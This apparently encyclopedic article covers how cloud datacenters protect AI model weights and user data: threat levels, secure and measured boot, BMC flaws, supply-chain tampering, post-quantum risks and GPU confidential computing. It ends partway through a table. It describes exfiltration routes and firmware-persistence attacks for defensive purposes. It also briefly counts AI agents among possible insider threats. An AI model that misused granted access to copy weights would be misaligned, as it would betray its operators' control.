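# Hardware and software security for AI workloads in cloud datacenters

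## What an AI datacenter has to protect, and from whom

Hardware and software security for AI workloads in cloud datacenters means keeping AI models, and the data people send to them, secret and unaltered while the models run on machines that often belong to someone else. It covers the locks on the building, the low-level software in each server, encryption built into the chips, software that separates customers' work, and caps on how much data can leave the network. Much of this comes from ordinary cloud computing, but an AI datacenter also has to protect the model's weights, a single file of unusual value.

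Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organization RAND, thieves would want the weights because they capture all the computing, data and research that went into training. That training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen copy cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief can also remove the developer's safety training, according to *Security*, Thiergart's 2025 talk on datacenter protection.

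Besides a model's weights, an AI datacenter handles users' prompts, the model's answers and training data, all of which need protection. Developers also guard what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper. Encrypted chips do little to protect these, because someone can reveal an insight to an outsider in conversation. They do far more to protect weights, which are huge and stored in places that can be listed.

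### Inside the server and around it

The DGX B300, a server sold by the chip maker NVIDIA, has the typical parts of an AI server. Two Intel processors run the operating system and control the attached devices; the processors and their software are together called the host. Eight accelerators, chips built for AI calculation, do the heavy arithmetic. In this server they are graphics processing units (GPUs), each with 288 gigabytes of its own memory, separate from the host's 2 terabytes. A general-purpose connection called PCIe joins the host to the GPUs, and a faster one, NVLink, joins the GPUs to each other. Eight network cards connect directly to the GPUs for traffic with other servers, and two more serve the storage and management networks. Eight drives hold cached data, and two hold the operating system.

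The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators control the server remotely. It has its own network port and offers a remote keyboard and screen. It still runs when so many power supplies have failed that the server cannot start. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, warn that the effects "can be catastrophic" if the wrong person gains this access.

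Thousands of such servers need a building-wide plan. The US standards agency NIST published a draft one in July 2026, in which Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, divide the computing environment into four zones:

- The computing zone contains the servers, their accelerators and the fast networks between them.
- The data storage zone holds training data and models.
- The access zone faces the outside world. It checks who is logging in, and an "AI gateway" there receives users' requests and routes them to servers.
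- The management zone is where administrators configure, monitor and log everything else. The BMCs connect to it over a network of their own.

The layout leaves out the building, the power and cooling equipment, the staff and the suppliers, which NIST is handling in separate work. An attacker could still target any of these.

### Where one set of weights goes

Security engineers classify data by what is happening to it. Data at rest is stored on a disk, and data in transit is travelling over a network (AWS, *Protecting data with encryption*). Data in use is in memory while a processor works on it. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that until recently, encryption covered only data at rest and in transit.

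Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. It runs a workload inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host should be unable to read or alter. It also uses attestation, a report signed by the hardware that identifies the device and the software it has loaded. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the technique began with host processors and was extended to NVIDIA's GPUs only with Hopper, the generation before Blackwell.

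Take a model with 2 trillion parameters at one byte each, which makes 2 terabytes. Suppose its developer stores it with AWS and runs it on a server like the B300. (Other providers' defaults may differ.) The weights then exist, whole or in pieces, in all of these places:

1. Object storage, the bulk store that holds the master file. AWS has encrypted every new upload since January 5, 2023, with keys that AWS manages. This defeats someone who walks off with a disk. It does not stop an intruder with a valid login, because the service decrypts the file for anyone it authorizes.
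2. The network between storage and server. AWS's *Encrypting Data-at-Rest and Data-in-Transit* promises encryption for all traffic between AWS datacenters. Within a customer's private network it is automatic only on supported server types, and any further encryption is the customer's choice.
3. Drives attached to the server. AWS encrypts fast local drives in hardware, and customers cannot switch this off. Network volumes are another matter: AWS's *Data storage and transfer* notes that a customer can attach encrypted and unencrypted ones side by side. In the B300, the cache drives are self-encrypting but the boot drives are merely "software encryptable", so a copy left there is in the clear unless an administrator has acted.
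4. Host memory, through which the weights commonly pass on their way to the GPUs. AWS keeps memory encryption on for certain processor types. That helps against someone who pulls out the memory modules, but the host's own software still reads plain data unless the workload runs in a TEE.
5. The PCIe link from host to GPU. Traffic here is plain by default and encrypted in confidential mode.
6. GPU memory, where the weights spend their working life. They are unencrypted there during computation, even in confidential mode, and the protection comes from blocking access. Guo and Tomlinson add that a GPU whose memory nobody has properly cleared may expose remnants to the next customer.
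7. The NVLink connections between GPUs, which carry intermediate results and, in training, updates to the weights. On Hopper this traffic stays unencrypted even when eight GPUs work together in a protected mode. Blackwell encrypts it, again only in confidential mode.
8. Everywhere else: backups, snapshots from training, copies for experiments. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights still sat on researchers' laptops.

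Default protection is good for data at rest, patchy for data in transit and mostly absent for data in use. The last item on the list can defeat the protections on the others because, as RAND pointed out, a thief who finds one less secure copy doesn't need to attack the well-guarded one.

Split across the server's eight GPUs, the model takes up 250 of each GPU's 288 gigabytes of memory, and the remaining 38 must hold the working data for every conversation in progress. (NVIDIA's user guide lists 2.3 terabytes of total GPU memory for the server, but its product page lists 2.1, which would leave even less room.) Operators can use larger systems, such as NVIDIA's DGX GB300, which has 72 GPUs and 20 terabytes of GPU memory. A developer with many users runs many servers, and each server or group of servers needs its own copy of the model.

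A thief could copy two terabytes out through the B300's two 400-gigabit storage and management ports in 20 seconds at full speed. Even the BMC's 1-gigabit port would need only about four and a half hours. These short transfer times are the reason for egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a protected network per unit of time.

### Who shares the machine

A cloud provider can rent out a server in several ways, which differ in how they isolate tenants (customers whose workloads share the provider's hardware) from one another. A virtual machine works like a complete computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor divides the physical server among virtual machines and enforces the boundaries between them. Providers often assign whole GPUs to a single virtual machine, though some allocate fractions of a GPU. A container is lighter than a virtual machine. It packages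 a program with the files it needs but shares the underlying operating system with neighboring containers, so a flaw in that system can let an attacker escape the container. Guo and Tomlinson list such "breakout" attacks for both containers and virtual machines.

In bare-metal rental, a customer gets a whole server, with no other tenants on it and usually no hypervisor from the provider. The customer also gets full access to the server, which may include its firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that runs before and beneath the operating system. Malicious firmware can survive a disk wipe and a reinstalled operating system, so one tenant could plant it to attack the next.

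The parties that share an AI datacenter have different interests. Consider a hospital that sends patient records to a model which one company owns and another hosts. The hospital wants neither company to read the records. The model's owner fears that the host's administrators could copy the weights, and that customers could imitate the model by querying it on a massive scale. The host runs code written by strangers, any of whom might attack its other customers. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "Trust Dilemma". No single mechanism resolves it. Confidential computing helps protect the hospital and the model's owner from the host, but it also prevents the host from easily inspecting workloads for malicious code.

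### The attackers

Another tenant starts with a legitimate account and shares hardware with the victim. A remote intruder has neither advantage and needs a stolen password or a software flaw to get in, after which the management zone is the obvious target. A dishonest administrator already controls the host, so defenses that rely on the host behaving correctly fail against this attacker. Someone with physical access can remove drives or attach an interposer, a device placed between a chip and its socket to observe or change the signals passing between them. A supplier can tamper with a component before it arrives. Attacks can also come through the software supply chain, as in December 2022, when attackers slipped a malicious component into that of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit. A state can combine all of these methods, with legal cover and years of preparation.

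Guo and Tomlinson add AI agents to the list of potential insiders, as programs that act on their own with access somebody granted them.

RAND sorted attackers' operations into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defined a Security Level (SL) to match each class. The resources listed below are upper bounds, taken from a reprint by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
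|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals (an insider has fewer resources but more access) | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100, across several professions | A year | $10 million |
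| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers its level is meant to stop, or most of their attacks, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the lower levels but did not agree about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

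The scale dates from 2024, when RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argued that a purpose-built SL5 facility for running finished models is feasible with proven technology if connectivity is limited and the software is fixed. RAND also measured attackers by headcount and budget, but AI now makes attacks cheaper and lets less skilled people carry them out, as Guo and Tomlinson observe. A ten-person gang in 2026 may well be capable of more than the table's third row implies. The levels remain the field's common vocabulary, but the headcounts are best read as rough. Thiergart's personal estimate in May 2025 was that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3.

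### The layers and what they rest on

RAND counted 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories, and warned that extra effort against one category does not make up for a gap in another. This is the usual argument for several layers of defense, though layers add up only if they fail independently, and these do not. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a stack in which each layer relies on the one beneath it, down to a root of trust, a component that everyone assumes is correct and from which the checks on everything else start. They also place "sophisticated physical attacks" outside what NVIDIA's confidential mode covers, which leaves those attacks to the building's physical security. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from an industry task force, accordingly treat physical security as the foundation for every other protection. They also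 note that memory isolation on Blackwell GPUs depends on a working TEE on the host processor.

Evidence about these security layers comes from several sources. Design documents describe what a mechanism should do, and measurements show how much it slows the workload. Laboratory attacks show that someone with physical access can break a mechanism, and how much money that takes. Adversarial tests check whether tenants are isolated from one another, and breaches at working providers show which routes real intruders took. Evidence about the most capable states comes mainly from expert analysis because, according to national security experts RAND interviewed, most of their operations never become public.

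| Layer | What it should stop | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Building and physical access | Anyone touching servers, cables or drives | Trustworthy staff, and suppliers who deliver untampered equipment |
| Firmware checks | Altered low-level software, whether from a supplier, an earlier tenant or an intruder in the BMC | An intact root of trust in the chip, which the building must shield from physical attack |
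| Encryption inside the chips | A host or administrator reading a workload's memory; simple taps on the links | Firmware checks, without which attestation means little; the building, against skilled physical attack |
| Tenant separation | One customer reaching another's data or the host | Firmware checks beneath the hypervisor; honest administrators, where chip encryption is off |
| Egress limits | Bulk copying of weights by an intruder already inside | A network with no unmetered way out, including through the BMCs; the building, so that nobody carries out a drive |

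## Design documents: how a server proves its firmware has not been changed

Several programs run one after another before a server's operating system starts. Code built into a chip runs first and loads the boot firmware, which on most servers follows a standard called UEFI. The boot firmware sets up the memory and attached devices, then loads a bootloader, which loads the operating system or hypervisor. Each program controls the machine while it runs and determines what runs next. Malicious code that runs early in this sequence can therefore hide from everything that starts later, including security software.

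Server makers use two defenses against firmware tampering, usually together. Secure boot blocks any program that lacks a valid signature. Measured boot lets the program run but first records what it is, so that another computer can check the record.

### Secure boot

The manufacturer creates a digital signature for its firmware with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes even one bit of the firmware, the signature no longer matches, and only the holder of the private key should be able to make a new, valid one.

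OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that Google developed with outside partners, applies this one stage at a time. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes the start of the sequence:

1. The chip powers on and runs code from read-only memory. Nobody can update this code after manufacture, so its designers kept it as simple as they could.
2. The code uses permanently stored public keys to check the signature on the next stage. These keys belong to the "Silicon Creator", the company behind the chip's manufacture.
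3. If the signature is valid, the next stage runs and hands over to the first program that belongs to the chip's owner.
4. The owner's program checks whatever it loads, and so on up to the operating system.

The owner cannot change the earliest stages, which only the Silicon Creator controls. A buyer of a used chip therefore has to trust the Silicon Creator but not the previous owner.

A valid signature shows who approved a program, but not whether the program is safe. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so many chips also store a minimum version number and reject anything older. The scheme also fails if the private key leaks. In July 2024 the security company Binarly showed that hundreds of computer models trusted a UEFI test key whose private half had leaked. Manufacturers had shipped the key even though its label included the words "DO NOT TRUST".

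### Measured boot

Measured boot relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file that matches it. Before each program starts, the one before it computes the new program's digest and sends it to a register in a security chip. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend it, by this rule:

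new register = H(old register, H(component))

Real hash functions such as SHA-256 give results too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version. Every digest and register value is a number from 0 to 99. The register starts at 0, and each extension replaces its value with the last two digits of 7 × old register + 3 × digest. Suppose an attacker alters the bootloader, which changes its digest from 18 to 19.

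| Component | Digest | Register, original server | Register, altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | 41 | 23 | 23 |
| Bootloader | 18 (altered: 19) | 15 | 18 |
| Operating system | 62 | 91 | 12 |

On the original server, the last step is 7 × 15 + 3 × 62 = 291, which leaves 91. With the altered bootloader, it is 7 × 18 + 3 × 62 = 312, which leaves 12. The final value changed even though the attacker did not modify the operating system.

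The altered bootloader is in control by the time the operating system loads, so it can send the chip false digests. But its own digest was added to the register before it started and cannot be removed. To hide the change, it would have to send a false digest that brings the register back to 91. This is easy with the toy rule, where sending 55 instead of 62 works. The security of measured boot depends on the fact that nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256.

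The final value shows that something changed but not what, so the server keeps a log of every digest. In the basic form of attestation, a remote computer, the verifier, sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the register's value. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report. The verifier can then replay the log to check whether it produces the register's value.

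The verifier also needs a list of correct digests to compare against, and keeping that list up to date is hard. A DGX B300 has 31 parts that may each run their own firmware, counting its processors, GPUs, network cards, drives and BMC. These parts come from several manufacturers that release updates on different schedules. Without an up-to-date list, an operator can learn which firmware the server started but cannot tell whether it is the correct firmware.

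Secure boot works even on a server with no network connection, but it accepts any firmware with a valid signature. Measured boot can reveal an outdated version or an unexpected setting. It does not stop the firmware from running, so someone has to act on its report, for instance by keeping the server off the network or, in confidential computing, by withholding the key that decrypts the model.

### Device identity

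A signed report is useful only if the verifier knows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies a root of trust that manufacturers can build into processors, accelerators and other datacenter chips. It ties the signing key to the hardware in three steps:

1. The factory burns a secret seed, different for every chip, into tiny fuses. The fuses hold it in scrambled form, and the chip unscrambles it only inside a vault that software cannot read.
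2. The chip derives a permanent pair of identity keys from this secret. The manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. The chip mixes a measurement of its firmware into the secret and derives another pair of keys, which it uses for reports. Altered firmware leads to different keys, and the certificate for those keys records the altered measurement.

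The verifier checks a chain of certificates. The identity key signs the reporting key's certificate, an intermediate authority at the manufacturer signs the identity key's certificate, and a root authority signs the intermediate authority's certificate. The verifier needs only the root authority's public key in advance. Caliptra also provides a second, renewable identity, so the buyer of a used server does not inherit the previous owner's.

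All this depends on the factory being honest and careful. Someone who copied the secrets during production might later impersonate the chips, and the specification does not cover factory security. Anyone who stole an authority's private key could certify fake chips, which is why Thales, a security vendor, tells manufacturers to protect the root and intermediate keys. Researchers with physical access have also extracted signing keys from processors already in use.

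### How the main designs compare

The large cloud companies built their own roots of trust before the open designs were ready. In 2017, Google presented Titan, Microsoft presented Project Cerberus, and AWS presented the Nitro system, which moves much of a server's management onto separate hardware.

| Design | Where it sits | What it does about firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Google Titan | A separate chip on the motherboard | Keeps the server from starting until it has checked the boot firmware |
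| AWS Nitro | A controller card and a security chip on the motherboard | Checks firmware at startup and blocks the host from rewriting it |
| Microsoft Project Cerberus | A separate chip between a processor and its firmware storage | Checks firmware before startup and filters later attempts to change it |
| OpenTitan | Usually a separate chip | Checks signatures, starting from unchangeable code |
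| Caliptra | Inside the processor, accelerator or other chip | Measures firmware and signs reports; an added subsystem handles updates and recovery |

The designs differ mainly in whether the root of trust is a separate chip. A separate chip is easier to add to an existing server, but it has to check firmware that travels over wires on the motherboard. According to CHIPS Alliance, an attacker with reasonable skill can defeat this check by placing an interposer on those wires, so that the root of trust receives clean firmware while the processor receives something else. Building the root of trust into the processor prevents this simple attack.

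Caliptra's design starts from three NIST principles for firmware security: protecting firmware from unauthorized changes, detecting corruption and recovering from it. The designers kept detection in the core and moved updates and recovery outside it, reasoning that a physical attacker can defeat those two functions wherever they are. The design also measures settings as well as code, because a debugging mode can let an operator read a customer's unencrypted data even when the chip's firmware is genuine. It supports two signatures on each update, one from the manufacturer to vouch for the firmware and one from the owner to approve its installation.

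Two chips that carry the Caliptra label and have identical Caliptra code could still differ a good deal in how well they resist an attacker with laboratory equipment. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's packaging. Defenses against other physical attacks, such as disturbing the power supply or analyzing power use, are only a "strong recommendation". The manufacturer is also responsible for the chip's physical layout and certification.

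Caliptra and OpenTitan have the advantage that outsiders can read their source code. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that the OpenTitan project runs more than 40,000 tests every night, which exercise over 90% of the design. This is good evidence against ordinary design mistakes, but it does not show that a particular factory built the chip as designed.

The draft SL5 standard requires AI accelerators to have a built-in root of trust with its own identity, protected key storage and attestation. In a weight enclave, the standard's isolated network for systems that handle protected weights, accelerators may run only signed and authorized code. Thiergart and colleagues warn that these features take years to develop, so AI companies have to press chip makers for them while chips are being designed.

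### Why the management controller is the weak point

Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware threats among the most significant an AI datacenter faces, and the BMC is an especially good target. It stays on when the rest of the server is off, and it can change boot settings, install firmware updates and control how the server starts. An intruder who takes over a BMC can use it to plant malicious boot firmware. Reinstalling the operating system removes neither that firmware nor the intruder's control of the BMC, and security software on the host usually cannot inspect the BMC.

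Researchers have found many weaknesses in BMCs. Guo and Tomlinson list leaked passwords, insecure programming interfaces that give full remote access, memory errors, and routes from the BMC into the host. An NVIDIA team that researches attacks on such systems has published an analysis of MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers, and has reported flaws in Supermicro's controllers.

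The most serious known MegaRAC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, has the maximum severity score of 10. The firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025. The BMC accepts some requests from its own host without a password, but it identified those requests using information that an outsider could fake. A remote attacker could therefore gain administrator access, install malicious firmware or permanently damage the server. AMI released a fix, but each server maker had to adapt it to its own products, and operators then had to take servers down to install it.

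On June 25, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added this flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw on that list. CISA did not identify the attackers or the victims, so the scale of the damage is unknown.

Neither secure boot nor measured boot would have stopped the break-in, because the flawed firmware was AMI's own and had a valid signature and the expected digest. Boot checks can show that a server is running the code its manufacturer released, but not that the code is free of flaws. They become useful after the break-in, when the intruder tries to install persistent code.

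The 2025 Supermicro findings concern that later step. In January 2025, Supermicro fixed a flaw, reported by NVIDIA's researchers, that let an attacker get altered BMC firmware past the signature check. In September, Binarly showed that the fix could be bypassed (CVE-2025-7937) and described a related flaw (CVE-2025-6198). In both cases, the firmware file itself specified which of its parts would be checked. An attacker could point the check to an untouched copy of the original code, so the signature verified correctly while the BMC ran altered code stored elsewhere in the file.

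An attacker needed administrator access to the BMC before using either Supermicro flaw. The MegaRAC flaw gave that kind of access, but on other makers' firmware. An attacker who found both kinds of flaw in one product could break in remotely and stay after the owner had wiped every disk. The most practical defense is to keep BMCs on an isolated network that few people can reach, which makes both kinds of flaw harder to use, including undiscovered ones.

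### When one customer follows another

A customer who rents a bare-metal server may be able to reach its boot firmware without breaking into anything. Guo and Tomlinson name this as one of two ways to reach the firmware, along with a successful attack on the BMC.

Eclypsium tested the risk in 2019 on a server rented from IBM's cloud. Its researchers made a harmless one-bit change to the BMC firmware, added a user account and gave the server back. They then rented the same machine again. IBM's cleaning process had deleted the account, but the altered firmware was still there. A malicious customer could have left spyware in the firmware. IBM responded that it would reinstall the factory firmware on every BMC between customers.

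Reinstalling firmware is good practice, but if the BMC itself carries out the update, malicious firmware can fake the installation. A root of trust outside the BMC detects this by checking the contents of the storage chip. AWS's Nitro hardware avoids much of the problem by preventing customers from rewriting the motherboard's firmware. This protection is important for AI work because developers often rent whole servers for speed.

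### Tampering before delivery

The same kind of alteration can happen before a server reaches its first owner. Guo and Tomlinson warn that heavy demand for AI hardware has produced a supply chain that is "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured". Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe US intelligence staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, adding surveillance implants, and then sending it on.

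Buyers can begin by choosing suppliers carefully. The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues calls for an inventory of critical parts, lists of approved manufacturers, more than one supplier where possible, and security requirements that also apply to subcontractors. It also calls for physical inspection, tamper detection and counterfeit testing when parts arrive.

Each method of inspection has its own blind spot:

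- **Attestation** exposes altered firmware and chips without a genuine identity. It does not reveal an extra component soldered to the board, because the verifier does not know to ask for a report from it. Nor does it reveal a malicious circuit inside a genuine chip, which will still have a valid certificate.
- **Seals and visual inspection** can reveal that someone opened a package or added a visible part. They reveal nothing if the tampering happened at the factory, before anyone applied the seal.
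- **X-rays** can show hidden parts on a circuit board when the buyer has a trusted board for comparison. They do not show the contents of a memory chip, and they lack the detail to check the circuits inside a processor.
- **Functional tests** confirm that a part does what it should. A well-made implant stays inactive until it receives a particular signal, so the part passes.
- **Electron microscopes** can show a chip's circuits, but preparing the chip destroys it. The buyer learns about the sample and has to hope that the rest of the batch matches.

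Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested the microscope method in 2023. Colleagues made 40 small changes to the design files of four chips, and the researchers found 37 of them by comparing the files with images of the chips. All three misses involved the chip with the smallest features, which was made with 28-nanometer technology. Current AI accelerators have much smaller features, so inspecting them would probably be harder.

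### If the signatures can be forged

These designs rely mainly on digital signatures, which use public-key cryptography and are secure only as long as nobody can work out a private key from the public one. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

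The companies did not name the affected algorithms or estimate what an attack would cost, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Two days earlier, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in current use. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse declined to identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

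Nobody outside the small group with access can therefore say whether firmware signatures are affected. The possibility is worth taking seriously because the recommended remedy is to replace today's public-key algorithms, mainly RSA and elliptic-curve methods, and most firmware signatures use one or the other. An attacker who could forge a manufacturer's signature could get secure boot to accept their own firmware, and one who could forge a chip's signature could get a verifier to accept a false report. The hashes in measured boot use different mathematics, but the report that carries them would no longer be trustworthy.

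A forger would still have to deliver the firmware through a BMC, a previous rental or the supply chain, so the defenses covering those routes would still be useful. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and placed it in "the domain of national security". That is only partly reassuring for an AI company, because SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop state attackers.

Firmware is also among the hardest things to repair. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that many people will get it through automatic updates. A public key in a chip's read-only memory cannot be updated that way. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports the US National Security Agency's warning that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be impossible to update after purchase. Some equipment will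 need replacing. The agency told operators of national security systems to prioritize these parts and to specify its approved algorithms when buying new ones. The warning came shortly before a January 1 deadline in the agency's existing transition plan (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. However, a company that rents its servers cannot replace the keys built into them, so it depends on the provider and the chip makers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were among eight companies that endorsed a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but the statement gives no dates for replacing hardware.

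Some roots of trust already support post-quantum signatures:

| Root of trust | Post-quantum support | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan, first generation | SLH-DSA signatures for secure boot | In Chromebooks by March 2026; Google expected to use it in its datacenters later that year |
| OpenTitan, second generation | ML-DSA signatures for secure boot and attestation, and ML-KEM for exchanging keys | In development as of March 2026 |
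| Caliptra 2.1 | ML-DSA signatures and ML-KEM | Design released in October 2025; chip makers have to build it into their products |

The first OpenTitan chip's post-quantum protection covers secure boot but not attestation, which Google lists as a feature of the next generation. Caliptra's newer algorithms run on a component that Microsoft developed, according to ABI Research, and CHIPS Alliance says the component includes protection against side-channel attacks. A published design must still be developed into a chip and manufactured before it can protect a server.

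SLH-DSA is a cautious choice for code that nobody can update, because its security depends only on hash functions, which engineers have studied for decades. Its keys take up little permanent storage. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* allots 40 bytes to each SLH-DSA key and 68 to each elliptic-curve key. An SLH-DSA signature is nearly 8 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature, but a server checks only a few signatures each time it starts. OpenTitan has room for both kinds of key, but the post-quantum key adds protection only if the operator configures the chip to require both signatures. If the chip accepts either one, an attacker needs to forge only the weaker.

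## Design documents: how confidential computing protects a model in use

Boot checks can establish which firmware and operating system a server started, but they do not stop that operating system, or the administrator who controls it, from copying a model's weights out of memory. Ordinary encryption doesn't help while the model is running, because the chips have to multiply unencrypted numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data, but it is not yet practical for AI models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

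Confidential computing lets the chips decrypt the weights and tries to prevent any other access to the decrypted copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a trusted execution environment (TEE) should isolate memory, produce attestation reports and disable debugging tools. An AI server needs this protection on both the host processor and the accelerators.

### On the host processor

Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization, currently SEV-SNP. Both put a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, inside the TEE. This is called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's older SGX technology protected a single program, which left less code to trust, but developers found it complex, slow and incompatible with much existing software, as Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues note in *ENCLAVEX* (2026).

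The processor encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with a separate temporary key that the hypervisor never receives. Without a further check, the hypervisor could still read the decrypted contents, because it runs on the same processor. The processor therefore records which virtual machine owns each page (a small block of memory) and blocks access by any other software.

The virtual machine needs to exchange data with disks and network cards, so it marks some memory pages as shared. The hypervisor can read everything in these pages, so the software inside the TEE has to encrypt data before putting it there.

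The hypervisor also controls when the virtual machine runs and whether it has a network connection. It can pause the machine, deny it resources or switch it off, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's confidential mode does not cover such attacks. These attacks can interrupt the customer's service without exposing its secrets, because the hypervisor cannot access the keys and the hardware destroys them when the machine shuts down.

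Traffic patterns can also leak information. Suppose a chatbot sends each token of its reply in a separate encrypted message as soon as the token is ready. Encryption hides the letters but usually not how many there are, so the host might see messages of 3, 8, 2 and 11 characters and the pause before each one. Researchers have used such patterns to guess the topics of conversations and reconstruct parts of replies. The software inside the TEE can reduce the leak by padding messages to a standard length or sending several tokens together.

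### On the GPU

NVIDIA's confidential mode grew out of copy protection for films. NVIDIA GPUs could already set aside a region of memory for decrypted video, and only the display hardware could send that video out of the chip. NVIDIA adapted this for computing on its Ampere GPUs, but that version could not stop an attacker from altering the data or the program. The H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first GPU with the full feature.

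A Hopper GPU that starts in confidential mode puts most of its memory behind firewalls that block reads by the host or other GPUs. The GPU also hides nearly all its control settings from the host and disables its debugging port and performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. The BMC, which can normally update a GPU's firmware and read its performance counters, gets only a basic health report.

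Each GPU has a permanent identity key that proves it is genuine. To encrypt data, the GPU and its driver software, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, create separate temporary keys through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side sends the other a number based on its own secret, and both can then calculate the same key, but an eavesdropper who sees both numbers cannot. The driver also checks the GPU's identity, because an impostor could take part in an exchange too.

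The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the weights reach it by a detour:

1. The driver encrypts a block of weights and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer.
2. The GPU copies the encrypted block across the PCIe link.
3. The GPU decrypts the block, checks that nobody has altered it, and stores it in protected memory.

Results return the same way. The extra copying slows some workloads, though NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed.

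The encryption method, AES-GCM, combines the key with a counter that must never repeat. Suppose it does repeat, and the key and counter produce the same pattern, 0110, for two four-bit messages. The sender encrypts each message by writing 1 wherever it differs from the pattern and 0 wherever it matches, so 1010 becomes 1100 and 0011 becomes 0101. An eavesdropper who compares the two encrypted messages in the same way gets 1001, which is also the difference between the originals, so anyone who knows one message can work out the other. A new counter value for each message prevents this by changing the pattern.

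The counter also defeats replays. If an attacker records message 5 and sends it again later, the receiver's counter has already moved to 6, so the check fails. Operators should also replace the key periodically, but as of August 2025 NVIDIA did not yet support this on Blackwell GPUs or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, where operators had to restart the virtual machine to get new keys (NVIDIA, 2025).

A newer method avoids the detour by having the PCIe hardware encrypt the link and the virtual machine give an approved GPU direct access to its private memory. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described it as a future option for the B200, a Blackwell GPU.

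NVIDIA compensates for Hopper's unencrypted NVLink connections by assigning all eight GPUs and their four switches to one virtual machine. This keeps other tenants off the links but doesn't protect them from someone with physical access. For Rubin, the newest generation, NVIDIA describes a single protected domain covering a rack's 72 GPUs, 36 host processors and the links between them.

### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

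Public descriptions conflict on whether a model stays encrypted while in use. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* says that models remain "cryptographically protected throughout the entire lifecycle of execution". Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential AI hosting, says that data in the GPU's cores and main memory stays unencrypted.

NVIDIA's technical documents support Tinfoil's account. NVIDIA's engineers have confirmed that the H100 does not encrypt its main memory, which sits inside the same sealed package as the processor, where common tools such as interposers cannot reach it. NVIDIA's release notes mention encryption between GPU and memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the package, and not for Hopper or the B200. Nertney and Mandakolathur briefly mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but they describe the GPU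 decrypting data when it arrives.

| Where the data are | H100 and H200 (Hopper) | B200 (Blackwell) | RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected domain |
| Host-to-GPU link | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected domain |
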